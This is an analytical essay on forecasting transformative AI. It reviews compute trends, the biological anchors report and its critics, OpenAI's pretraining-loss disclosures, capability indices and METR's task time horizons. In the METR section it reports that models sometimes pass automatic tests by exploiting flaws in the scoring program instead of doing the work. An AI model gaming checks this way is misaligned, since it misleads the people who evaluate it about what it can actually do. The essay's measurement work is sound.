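| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Time for required compute to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Performance in six domains | 13 to 36 months | 1.3× to 1.9× |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Performance of frontier AI | About 8 months | 3× |

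Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, the slowest rate gives 6.5× a year and the fastest gives 15×. A tenfold increase then takes 1.2 years at the slowest rate and 0.85 years at the fastest. The difference matters little when the requirement is close, but if it is ten factors of ten away, the two rates reach it almost four years apart.

Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target by 2019, with most of the available compute savings already made. But forecasters care most about tasks that no model can yet do, and nobody can calculate a saving for those because no older model has succeeded with any amount of compute.

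Effective compute is therefore not fully independent of capability trends. If a forecaster estimates algorithmic progress from rising benchmark scores, combines it with training compute, and uses the total to predict benchmark scores, the reasoning is partly circular. The trend may still hold, but a forecast based on effective compute and a matching one based on benchmarks are not two independent pieces of evidence.

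### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to put a number on the requirement. The report estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, and uses the human brain to judge how much is enough. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and the later post describe it, the method has four steps:

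1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with today's algorithms, to train a neural network that performs as much.
3. Reduce that figure over time as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much compute the largest developer can afford, and find the year in which it is enough.

For step 1, Cotra relied on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimates spread out in step 2, because training compute is the product of three numbers: the computation per second, the seconds one attempt at a task takes, and the number of attempts the model needs. If a model can learn everything from one-second tasks, the middle number is 1. That number rises to 86,400 if the model has to practise on day-long tasks, and to about 30 million if the tasks last a year. So Cotra had separate anchors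 for short, medium and long tasks.

Other anchors counted biological computation instead. One used the computation that a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP (30 years at 10^15 FLOP per second). That is only three times what GPT-3 took, and Cotra thought machines would need far more. At the other extreme, she counted the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, more than 10^40 FLOP. She gave most of the weight to the brain-sized networks and little to the two extremes. The weighted result was about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly twelve factors of ten above GPT-3. This led to a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

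All of that spread in dates came from uncertainty about the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the report used single values, with no uncertainty, for important variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the report's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, against 10.7× in Epoch AI's data. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, for which Cotra assumed 1.3× a year and Epoch AI found 3×. She based her figure mainly on Hernandez and Brown, lowered it to be cautious, and said she spent less time on this input than on any other.

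Under the crossing-date formula, twelve factors of ten take 21.6 years at 3.6× growth a year but 11.7 years at 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises growth to about 8.3× a year and shortens the wait to 13 years. Cotra's own median was later than the 21.6-year figure implies because she expected growth in spending to slow.

A fuller treatment of the uncertainty would have found that the compute requirement and the growth rate contributed about equally. If the requirement has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, which is plausible given how far apart the anchors are, the date has a standard deviation of about seven years at the assumed growth rate. Over such a long wait, a typical error of one-third in the growth rate adds another seven. The forecast needed growth rates for both physical compute and algorithmic progress, and only the first was well measured.

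### Does the brain say anything about the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought the mistake was using the brain at all. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his objection as a series of imagined conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is required at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of only the first. The requirement must fall as knowledge grows, while the supply of computing power rises, so the two lines will cross eventually, but forecasters can't predict when from the supply alone.

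He thinks the brain does not fill the gap, because it uses computation so differently from a machine. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person recognises at a glance has to take about a hundred steps in sequence, with enormous numbers of neurons working in parallel. Chips can do long sequences of steps very fast. He compares using the brain's computation as a benchmark to forecasting human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, roughly the power the brain runs on. People can see that the energy forecast is absurd because they know how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, and he thinks this ignorance makes the computation comparison look better than it is.

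Yudkowsky's comparison of compute with watts goes too far. Researchers have measured how language models improve with training compute across many model sizes, and no one has found a similar relationship for power consumption. Compute is therefore a reasonable scale on which to look for the requirement. But those measurements don't single out the brain's position on the scale, so his narrower point stands. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's forecast would hardly change if she had kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel. He cannot tell whether that reflects good design or luck.

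Yudkowsky also suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level GPT-4 later reached. Models still recognisably descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond that level, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in 2026. This isn't a perfectly clean test of his prediction, since reinforcement learning also contributed a lot to those models. He was closer than Cotra on the date. He expected transformative AI before 2050 because either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find better ones, and so far existing methods have worked quickly.

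Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but defended a more modest use of the report. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, says that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the method supposes, by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. Data, engineering and experiments could delay them, and a breakthrough could make the calculation irrelevant. He argues that once brute force is affordable, somebody will either use it or have found something cheaper. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks by 2060, and could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed by 2100.

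Karnofsky used this to estimate the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75% for 2060. His reply answers Yudkowsky's objection about differences between brains and machines, because a better design than the brain's would only bring the date forward, but it does not answer the objection that brute force might fail however much compute developers use. He responds to the second objection that forty years is a long time in which to solve other problems, which is a judgement about research that relies little on biology.

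The bound is also only as reliable as the trend behind it. If effective compute grew 10.7× a year from GPT-3 onward, it would pass even the evolutionary anchor in the late 2030s, decades earlier than Cotra projected. That date deserves little trust, because neither chips nor money can sustain such growth for so long, and a multiplier measured on one generation of models becomes less meaningful when extrapolated over seventeen orders of magnitude. Still, the revision moves the bound earlier and makes a forecast of 2080 harder to defend than it was in 2021.

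The bound rules out almost no early dates. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Kokotajlo said he would be mildly surprised if AI had not caused an irreversible turning point by 2036. He thought that brain-sized networks, together with what researchers had learned about scaling, already made several routes plausible. Karnofsky replied that GPT-3 had been available for more than a year and was within a factor of a thousand of the brain's size, yet nobody had got it to do anything much like a person's job. Both accepted the calculation but disagreed about how much existing models could do, which the report did not measure.

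### What replaced the brain

Better measurements of existing models have since reduced the need for brain-based estimates. Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE kept a brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI on research. The AI Futures Project instead used METR's time horizons to set the requirement. It relates effective compute to the length of tasks that past models could complete, chooses the task length that an Automated Coder would need, and calculates the effective compute that implies. This was impossible in 2020, because GPT-3 could do hardly any long tasks and METR had not yet measured how task length grew.

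The disagreement over the requirement is now narrower. The 125-fold gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo is about two orders of magnitude, whereas Cotra's anchors covered more than sixteen, though the two scales differ and the comparison is loose. Forecasters now derive the requirement from the same benchmark trend they are extrapolating, instead of from the brain, so they no longer have a separate estimate of how much compute is enough. They mainly use compute to estimate how long that trend can keep its pace before limits on chips and money slow it down.

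## Pretraining loss and the abilities it does not predict

Pretraining loss is the first measurement of what a lab's training compute produces. It should be a better guide to ability than compute because it also reflects better algorithms and data, which a forecaster would otherwise have to estimate separately. Until November 2026, outsiders could hardly check this, because labs rarely published the loss of their largest models.

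### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads a text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for each of the other tokens.

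Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.07. The perplexity is e^1.07, or about 2.9, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A better model that raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.2 has a loss of 0.84 and a perplexity of 2.3. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, but no model can achieve that on ordinary text, because most sentences could sensibly continue in several ways.

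Small differences in loss matter because they add up over a passage. If one model's loss is 0.15 nats per token lower than another's, the first model typically gives a 100-token passage a probability about three million (e^15) times as high.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the amount of training text and the compute. Each relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude, according to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook. A lab can therefore train a series of small models and extend the line to predict the loss of a very expensive run before paying for it. In the 2020 fits, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

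Loss is smooth partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens. Predicting some tokens takes grammar, while predicting others takes arithmetic or knowledge of a particular programming library. A model may pick up any one of these skills suddenly, but models learn different skills at different scales, so the average smooths out the individual jumps.

These scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to time. Loss falls steadily from year to year only if labs keep scaling up and improving their methods at a steady pace.

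### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026. The company tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Pachocki gives approximate losses for three of them and links each loss to what the model could do. The perplexities and probabilities below are calculated from his figures.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
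|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning in text |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get solutions one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research, perhaps as early as 2027, with AI finding many improvements to pretraining in a short time.

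He prefers loss to benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date. GPT-2 could have done almost nothing on today's tests, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests of GPT-2's time, but researchers have kept using loss. He also believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He therefore wants labs to agree not to go below a set loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

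Pachocki lists four problems with pretraining loss as a measure. Labs use different test data and train on different mixtures, so they cannot easily compare their losses. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect advances made outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning. And the lowest loss a model could reach is unknown, because nobody knows how unpredictable the test data are.

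The unknown floor makes it hard to extrapolate loss. If the floor is 0.50, the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the loss that any model could still remove. If the floor is 0.65, it removed 58%, and the next few hundredths will be much harder to remove. Pachocki expects progress in loss to look slower near the floor while each small drop brings a larger gain in intelligence. A forecaster who saw the curve flatten would then have to decide whether AI progress was slowing or loss was becoming a less sensitive measure of it.

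### The break in February 2026

Two days after the disclosure, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published METR's analysis of the data. In their two-line fit, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, the annual decline in loss steepened sevenfold in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have expected a loss of 0.76 in about 2032, but OpenAI had a model with that loss within a year.

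The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow period, which a straight line fits badly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the fitted line's rate. It then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

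GPT-4.5 had reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. About a fifth of the fall from GPT-5.2 to 0.76 therefore only brought the loss back to GPT-4.5's level. If the 0.76 model dates from late summer 2026, OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.08 per year from GPT-4.5 onward, which is half of METR's steeper slope but still several times the earlier pace.

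Pachocki attributes the smaller part of the break to automation, although he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR has estimated that greater use of AI in research could explain about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up on certain tasks this year, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary research is enough to explain OpenAI's break and criticises METR for omitting this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply all of that research and use the extra compute it had accumulated. gw estimates that GPT-6.2, the newest model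 in the series, came five or six months after that model, which leaves room for a large training run of three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks others should have to beat it.

I find this more convincing than a sudden effect of automation, which isn't needed to explain the timing. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

A catch-up ends when the accumulated research and compute run out, and loss should then fall more slowly again. If automation is causing the steep decline, it should continue or get steeper.

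Measurement may also explain some of the pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then equal 0.86 on the old scale, and the curve would be less flat in the flat years. This would not explain the 2026 break unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has little held-out data.

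The choice of test data is another possible cause. Models trained on more code will predict code better, even if they improve less at everything else. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions about how much code to include. Pachocki himself says that the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is a poor guide to their general ability, because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the results on benchmarks instead of using loss on a fixed dataset, because they were comparing models trained on different data. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their runs were about ten million times smaller than today's largest, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If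 it does, most progress comes from changes in data, which make losses hard to compare.

More data from OpenAI could narrow down the explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would only have scaled up. If they lay below it, the company would have found better methods or data. Losses on ordinary prose would show how much of the gain is specific to code, and losses per character instead of per token would remove the effect of the tokenizer.

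### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan answered Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
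| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points although their losses are almost the same. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with extensive reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

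Abilities improved quickly in the years when pretraining loss was nearly flat. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist traces that acceleration to OpenAI's models, with no similar change at Anthropic until late 2025. So OpenAI drove the field's speed-up while its own pretraining loss barely changed.

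Low expectations of pretraining also proved misleading. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarised press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their recent large training runs. OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The loss figures are consistent with a modest gain, but fourteen months later loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-4.

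Labs can compare base models if they share test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. That suggests Microsoft has caught up with a recent OpenAI model in pretraining. It doesn't show how good Microsoft's finished models are, since models with equal losses have differed by 22 index points.

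Kaplan also warns that loss would become easier to game if it were made an official limit, and that labs might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning. Such a limit would make the loss record less useful to forecasters, because labs would have a reason to improve their models in ways that loss does not measure.

### Whether smooth loss means smooth abilities

Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He had been making a similar argument for years. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of written conversations between him and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

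Christiano expected abilities to grow fairly continuously, because if an ability is valuable, many people will work on it, and somebody will build a slightly worse version before anyone builds a good one. Yudkowsky accepted that measures such as loss could follow smooth curves, but thought forecasters could learn little from such a curve about what a model at a given point on it could do. He compared this to human evolution, in which brains grew gradually over millions of years while farming, writing and space flight all came at the very end.

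Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought the result unlikely, and a two-to-one ratio between their probabilities is weak evidence for his general view. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models had also changed little in the preceding two years, so the result probably came more from training after pretraining than from any jump along the loss curve.

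In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10^23 FLOP, so a forecast based on GPT-3's threshold would have been too low by a factor of about five.

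Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently, succeeds on 3% of questions. At 80% it succeeds on 11%, at 90% on 35%, and at 95% on 60%. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score seems to jump suddenly from near zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the sharp jumps on the arithmetic tasks became smooth curves.

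Their argument explains how a smooth fall in loss can produce sudden abilities, but the abilities are still sudden for the people affected. One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, and a cyberattack that fails at its last stage does not give the attacker access. To use the argument, forecasters have to know which steps a task requires and measure how reliably models perform each one before the models can do the whole task.

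Prediction works moderately well for familiar tests and small increases in scale. Researchers who used small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, came within 2 percentage points on four of eight benchmarks and were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict partly because it depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers, as well as on how much it gives the right one, and that spread changes irregularly with scale. All of these tests already existed and the small models could already score on them, whereas nobody had such a starting point for the mathematical results at 0.76.

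The same gap affects Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get there about five to six months after the 0.76 model at METR's recent slope, or about three years after it at the earlier slope. The window includes the point where a model typically gives the correct token a 50% chance, but there is no known reason to expect anything special there. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress, so a forecaster who knew the exact crossing date would still have to guess what the model could do.

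## Capability indices and task time horizons

Models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in what they can do, so forecasters also test finished models. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. No single test is useful for long, because models now move quickly through the range between these extremes. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to put many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model, and METR's time horizon does it by measuring how long tasks take people.

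### How an index combines many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, described the method behind the index. Each model has an unknown ability C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a, which is large if scores on that benchmark rise sharply with ability. A model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The models do not all need to take the same tests, as long as enough of them take more than one to link the tests together.

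Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. B's odds of success (successes per failure) are 19 times A's on both tests. If model C then scores 95% on the hard test, its odds there are 19 times B's, so C is as far above B as B is above A. The easy test would barely show the gap between B and C, because the formula implies that C would score 99.7% on it, compared with B's 95%.

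The same formula helps explain why the index looks linear. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a constant factor. If a lab starts at 1% on a test and its odds grow tenfold a year, its scores in the next four years are 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The raw scores start slowly, leap and then level off, while the index rises by the same amount every year. The index could still have curved, because the formula doesn't force progress to be steady. The choice of formula also determines which steps count as equal. A different S-shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, so a trend that is straight on one scale might bend on the other.

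After the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, the best score rose by about 15 points a year through the end of 2025, up from about 8. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports growth of 16.4 points a year in that version since August 2025. This is higher than Epoch AI's latest rate of 14, but it covers a shorter and later period.

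The 2024 acceleration may be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, but the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which examined the company's data, cautioned that this index also covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

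Index points have no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster cannot directly tell which score would mark an Automated Coder. One option is to convert points into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks that a computer can score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original suite combined three sets of very different difficulty. One consisted of 66 single steps from software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

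The time that skilled people take on each task, measured or estimated by an expert, puts all the tasks on one scale. AI models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the group fits a logistic curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

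where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, so making a task ten times longer cuts the model's odds of success by a factor of almost four. This shallow curve makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the results. If the success rate on tasks near the horizon had been 55% instead of 50%, the estimated horizon would have been about 40% longer.

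Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

A model with a five-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, and it still fails many tasks that take a person one hour. The human time depends on who does the task. METR's figures are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist in the task's field might be up to ten times faster.

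### How the doubling time depends on the data

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that task time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. It added that they might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate rested on only six models. The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, made the faster rate look more credible. The table shows how long each rate would take to multiply the horizon by 50, roughly the increase from a work week to a work year.

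| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a 50-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, old and new tasks combined | 196 days | 3.6× | 36 months |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6× | 31 months |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9× | 24 months |
| Models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17× | 16 months |

The long trend did not change with the new tasks, partly because METR did not re-estimate its earliest points, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Testing them would have required major changes to the software through which models use tools, so the combined series keeps their old values. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and companies had withdrawn some of the others. METR found that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than the original.

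The rounded horizons in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also show that the doubling time depends on the starting point. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew from 4 to 40 minutes in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months.

Fitting a trend only to recent models gives a better picture of the current pace, but with fewer data points, a single unusual model can change the slope. A confidence interval does not help choose the period to fit, because it accounts for noise around the fitted trend but not for uncertainty about which period to use.

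An error in the analysis, which METR (2026) corrected in March 2026, mattered much less. It was in the regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the cut grew steadily from zero for early-2024 models to 20% for late-2025 models, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

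### When a model solves most of the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it had almost run out of tasks that leading models usually failed. Its suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, although the January revision had enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number of long ones. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview.

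Such estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. A model sometimes passes an automatic test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose it solves half of the tasks near its horizon honestly and cheats on another tenth. Counting the cheating as success would raise its success rate from 50% to 60%, which would double the horizon if its curve were as shallow as that of Opus 4.5. In June 2026, METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed with how it scored cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

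Horizons at 80% success rely more on shorter tasks, which are more plentiful. For a time, they also showed less progress than horizons at 50%. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did no better than older models at 80%. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two trends had moved together but separated after OpenAI's o3, when the 80% trend returned to its earlier slope. They took this as a sign that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates, and some of METR's staff suspected the same.

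### The November 2026 update

METR released a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026, with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the task time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

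That is evidence against an early slowdown. At the start of the year, *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of computing power and could not keep growing as quickly once that share became large. It forecast a return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by autumn, though it could still come in 2027. The new tasks also complicate the comparison, since the previous change of task suite steepened the trend by itself.

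The models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised, and welcomed the inclusion of more creative work.

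The crucial unknown for a forecast is whether judgment is only behind by a fixed amount or is also improving more slowly. A fixed lag would delay the Automated Coder by a fixed time, but if judgment is improving more slowly, the delay would grow with the length of the forecast and the main trend would become a poor guide. METR has no earlier results on the November tests, so those tests cannot show which is happening.

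### Tasks that a computer can check

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin had already objected to METR's reliance on checkable tasks, drawing on METR's own published list of how its tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring requires solutions in a fixed format and leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks have tight resource limits or penalties for a single mistake. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too heavily from its own circle, which would distort the human times that the whole scale is based on.

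The lack of realism matters more because models don't improve equally fast at everything. Labs train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR chose its tasks by the same criterion, so the benchmark may cover the very kind of work that is improving fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is far short of a work week.

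METR's measure still has advantages that no other quantity in the middle of the chain offers. Anyone can understand a week of work, whereas an ECI score of 160 or a loss of 0.70 has no such interpretation. Models do the tasks themselves, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how useful AI is, and METR can run the same tasks on each new model. The tasks are also relevant, because an Automated Coder has to write, debug and test software, and a model that failed METR's tasks would almost certainly fail at that job.

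Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or transform the economy. His conclusion is reasonable for the economy as a whole but goes too far for the Automated Coder. Long horizons on checkable software tasks are close to a necessary condition for the Automated Coder, but they are not sufficient, which is why forecasters disagree so much about the threshold.

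### Which horizon is enough

Cotra gives a reason to think the threshold could be low. Several programmers can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what came before, but people can divide a month-long project and almost always divide one that takes years. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks at most, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since breaking up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and could keep far more detailed records than human teams.

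Her argument also implies that the measure may fail at long horizons, because a task that takes one person a year may be no harder than several shorter ones. A colleague at METR has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take, which would leave out work that people can do in parallel.

Kokotajlo's threshold is one year at 80% success and Lifland's is 125 years. A forecaster could also doubt that any finite horizon is enough, because a model might complete checkable tasks of any length and still choose bad projects.

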